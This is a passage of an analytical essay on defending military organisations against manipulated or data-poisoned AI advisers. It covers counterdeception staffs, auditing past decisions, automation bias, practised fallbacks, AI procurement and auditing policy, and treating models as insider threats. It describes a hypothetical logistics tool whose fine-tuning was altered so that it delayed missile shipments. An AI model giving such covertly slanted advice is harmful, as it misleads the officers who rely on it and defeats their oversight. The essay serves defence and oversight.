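Heuer proposed a counterdeception staff in 1981, the year before the CIA formed its group. His proposal was narrower than Bruce's. He thought individual analysts, helped by structured techniques, should normally test explanations with and without deception. He made an exception for questions too big for one person, such as whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms control talks. Reinterpreting a large body of familiar evidence on the opposite assumption is hard, and Heuer doubted that anyone would do it without strong backing from the organisation.

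He added that the staff should become "neither an analytical elite nor an institutionalized devil's advocate". He recommends using a devil's advocate to work through deception scenarios, so he presumably objects only to making the role permanent. Someone whose job is to argue for deception in every case will give the same warning whether or not there is any, so colleagues learn nothing from it. An elite could lead everyone else to stop looking for deception.

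Bruce would accept dedicated units, small cells that support several departments, or specialists placed in ordinary teams. He calls the last option the least disruptive but perhaps the weakest, because an organisation loses expertise and institutional memory when nobody works on the subject full time.

The case for specialists seems stronger with AI advisers than it was with Soviet missiles. Scanning a model's weights or searching its fine-tuning data takes skills and access that a supply officer does not have, and one team can examine a model that twelve headquarters share. But the team will miss the best clues if it has no easy way to hear from the supply officer, who knows, for example, when a particular battery is about to run out of missiles.

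### What a discredited source leaves behind

Switching off a manipulated adviser does not correct the judgements people formed while using it. Heuer tentatively suggests that false impressions survive, as they did in the suicide-note experiment, because people who receive evidence think of causes that would explain it, and those causes still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited.

Suppose an agent reports that an enemy division has moved north. An analyst infers that the enemy wants the northern port, which would also explain a new road and a fuel depot. When the agent turns out to be under enemy control, the theory about the port still explains the road and the depot. The analyst can also tell himself that the report was true even though the enemy sent it, or that the case against the agent is weak.

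Warning people about this may not help much. Heuer describes an experiment on a related error, adjusting too little from a first estimate. People kept making the error even after the researchers had shown it to them and urged them to avoid it. He suggests ignoring the old judgement and starting again, but admits that no experiment shows people can do this. It is probably safer to give the question to somebody who never saw the first answer.

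Organisations have the same difficulty for more mundane reasons. The American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons still drew on a defector whom the agencies had judged a fabricator months earlier. A notice withdrawing a source does little good if it does not reach everyone who has used the source. If Heuer's explanation is right, the notice should also give another account of the facts the bad report seemed to explain.

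### Repairing past decisions

A staff can repair only the decisions it can find, so for every recommendation it needs a record of the model's exact version, its standing instructions, the documents it read, its answer, and what the officer then did. The officer's action is easy to leave out because it may be taken by telephone or in another system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want military AI systems to keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning so that others can audit them, but nobody can tell from a log of the software's output who relied on it.

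Investigators could find most of the 48 shipments of missiles and parts that the altered logistics tool wrongly delayed by rerunning its eight weeks of requests through a clean copy. The staff could then release any shipments still waiting. They could not undo the late arrivals, but they could revisit decisions that followed from them. For example, a commander who saw his missile batteries running low on supplies might have closed a port or moved aircraft to the rear, in an order that did not mention the tool.

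Such decisions multiply quickly. If ten slanted assessments each contribute to three later papers, and each of those to three more, the staff has 130 documents to review, and 120 of them may never mention the AI system. The staff should begin with decisions that it can still reverse and that would do the most harm if wrong. Officers who did not make the original decisions should do the reviewing, because the officers who made them have a reason to find that nothing needs changing.

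The tool's past decisions may also be reused as training data. If the developer fine-tunes the next version on eight weeks of altered recommendations, that version could learn the same slant after everyone believes it is gone.

### Whether officers overrule bad advice

Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that officers reliably reject bad advice, which makes all this more important. They warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system's output too much and check it less, particularly when time is short and the system has combined several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They also expect officers who keep deferring to AI to lose the skill to do the work themselves. Both dangers are plausible, but their memo gives no figures for how often officers accept wrong advice. In April 2026 Hershkovitz still called for deeper study of how people perceive uncertainty in AI behaviour and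 how organisations respond to suspected poisoning.

A useful measurement would have to cover how often officers overrule good advice as well as bad, because counting only the bad advice they catch could make a harmful review look successful. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each to send a shipment or delay it, and 100 are wrong. If an officer overrules half of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the 900 right ones, he corrects 50 errors and introduces 90, raising the total from 100 to 140. His review does more good than harm only if he overrules fewer than about 5.6 per cent of the right recommendations.

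The balance changes if an enemy has concentrated the errors in certain recommendations. An officer who knows which recommendations an enemy would most like to alter can overrule those more freely, because more of them are likely to be wrong.

### A fallback that people have practised

Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under that uncertainty. He also wants exercises that show how analysts and decision makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable.

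Whether a fallback is usable depends on practice. If an officer can settle a supply request by hand in 15 minutes, the week's 1,000 requests take 250 hours, or about 21 hours at each of the twelve headquarters, which one officer at each could manage. If lack of practice makes the work take three times as long, each headquarters needs about 62 hours, which is too much for one person. A staff short of time could settle only the 40 requests for air-defence missiles and parts by hand and leave the rest to the tool. Those 40 would take practised officers ten hours in all.

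A fallback also answers Hershkovitz's objection about speed. Commanders work more slowly when they cannot tell whether advice reflects reality or an enemy's tampering, and the enemy gains the initiative. An enemy could cause this delay without touching the tool, by spreading a convincing rumour that he had corrupted it. He would gain much less if the staff could work without the tool for a week while engineers investigated.

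### Who has to look

Hershkovitz observes that responsibility for protecting training data and models is fragmented. Developers hold the weights and most of the training data. The agency that buys a system often controls the documents the system reads and knows which decisions followed from its advice. An outside auditor sees whatever the developer and the agency agree to show. An investigation of the logistics tool might need evidence from both the developer and the agency, and each could reasonably assume the other had already checked.

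In the United States, the newest duties fall on developers and are voluntary. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for promises the companies had made in September. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

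The commitments may also miss the kind of manipulation that matters most to a commander who relies on AI advice. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A slanted adviser can do damage without any unexpected access, by ranking the wrong shipment first in the system it is meant to use. An auditor could still look for this, and access to the weights and training data seemed to help in the blind audit at Anthropic. However, an auditor at the developer would probably not see a ministry's own fine-tuning examples or maintenance bulletins.

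Buyers can demand more through their contracts, and American procurement rules are changing quickly. On 1 October the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued an AI policy that officials can use at once, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Later that month the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neutrality doesn't rule out tampering, since a model that answers political questions impartially could still have been manipulated to hold back missile parts.

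A bipartisan Senate bill comes closer to addressing the problem, as it would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want acquisition standards that go further and cover decision support, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Suppliers would have to show that their systems resist manipulation and provide faithful, readable reasoning. They would also have to disclose any system behaviour that engineers cannot explain.

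Hershkovitz wants governments to treat public datasets, model repositories and cloud platforms as possible targets of attack. He also wants them to require records of where data came from when developers create a dataset or model, instead of waiting until an agency deploys it. He accepts that such checks could burden innovation. The checks would also miss most of what an insider does with data from a genuine source.

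### Treating the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies assume any advanced model they use could be compromised (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He argues that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular weights. He wants companies to manage models as they already manage powerful employees, limiting their access and logging what they do without assuming they are malicious. These controls would sit outside the model.

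Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports Nadella's principles, starting with the point that users should not simply rely on the model maker's assurances. He also says that no model should be the only support for an important outcome or check its own work. Each meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and audits should not depend on the model under review. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and companies should tell those affected when a system fails or is compromised.

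These controls are better suited to a model that acts than to one that advises. An emergency brake is useful only after somebody has noticed a problem, and a slanted recommendation does harm when an authorised officer acts on it. Limiting the model's access to information may help more. If the logistics tool has no data on where enemy aircraft are gathering, an adversary will find it harder to make it delay missiles mainly in that sector. But a sound tool could have used that data to send missiles where they were most needed.

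The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that buyers now bear the cost and liability, while the advice comes from a company that sells them AI. A large defence ministry could probably afford a second model, secure logs and its own auditors. A small one might not, and would then have to trust the supplier.

Careful review also takes time. If Maven had proposed all of the roughly 340 targets a day that American forces struck in Iran, and an officer had spent half an hour checking each, the checks would have taken 170 hours a day, or the full working day of about 21 officers. An armed force of that size can find 21 officers, but the half-hour delay may be a bigger problem, because a target that is about to move could be gone before the officer has finished.
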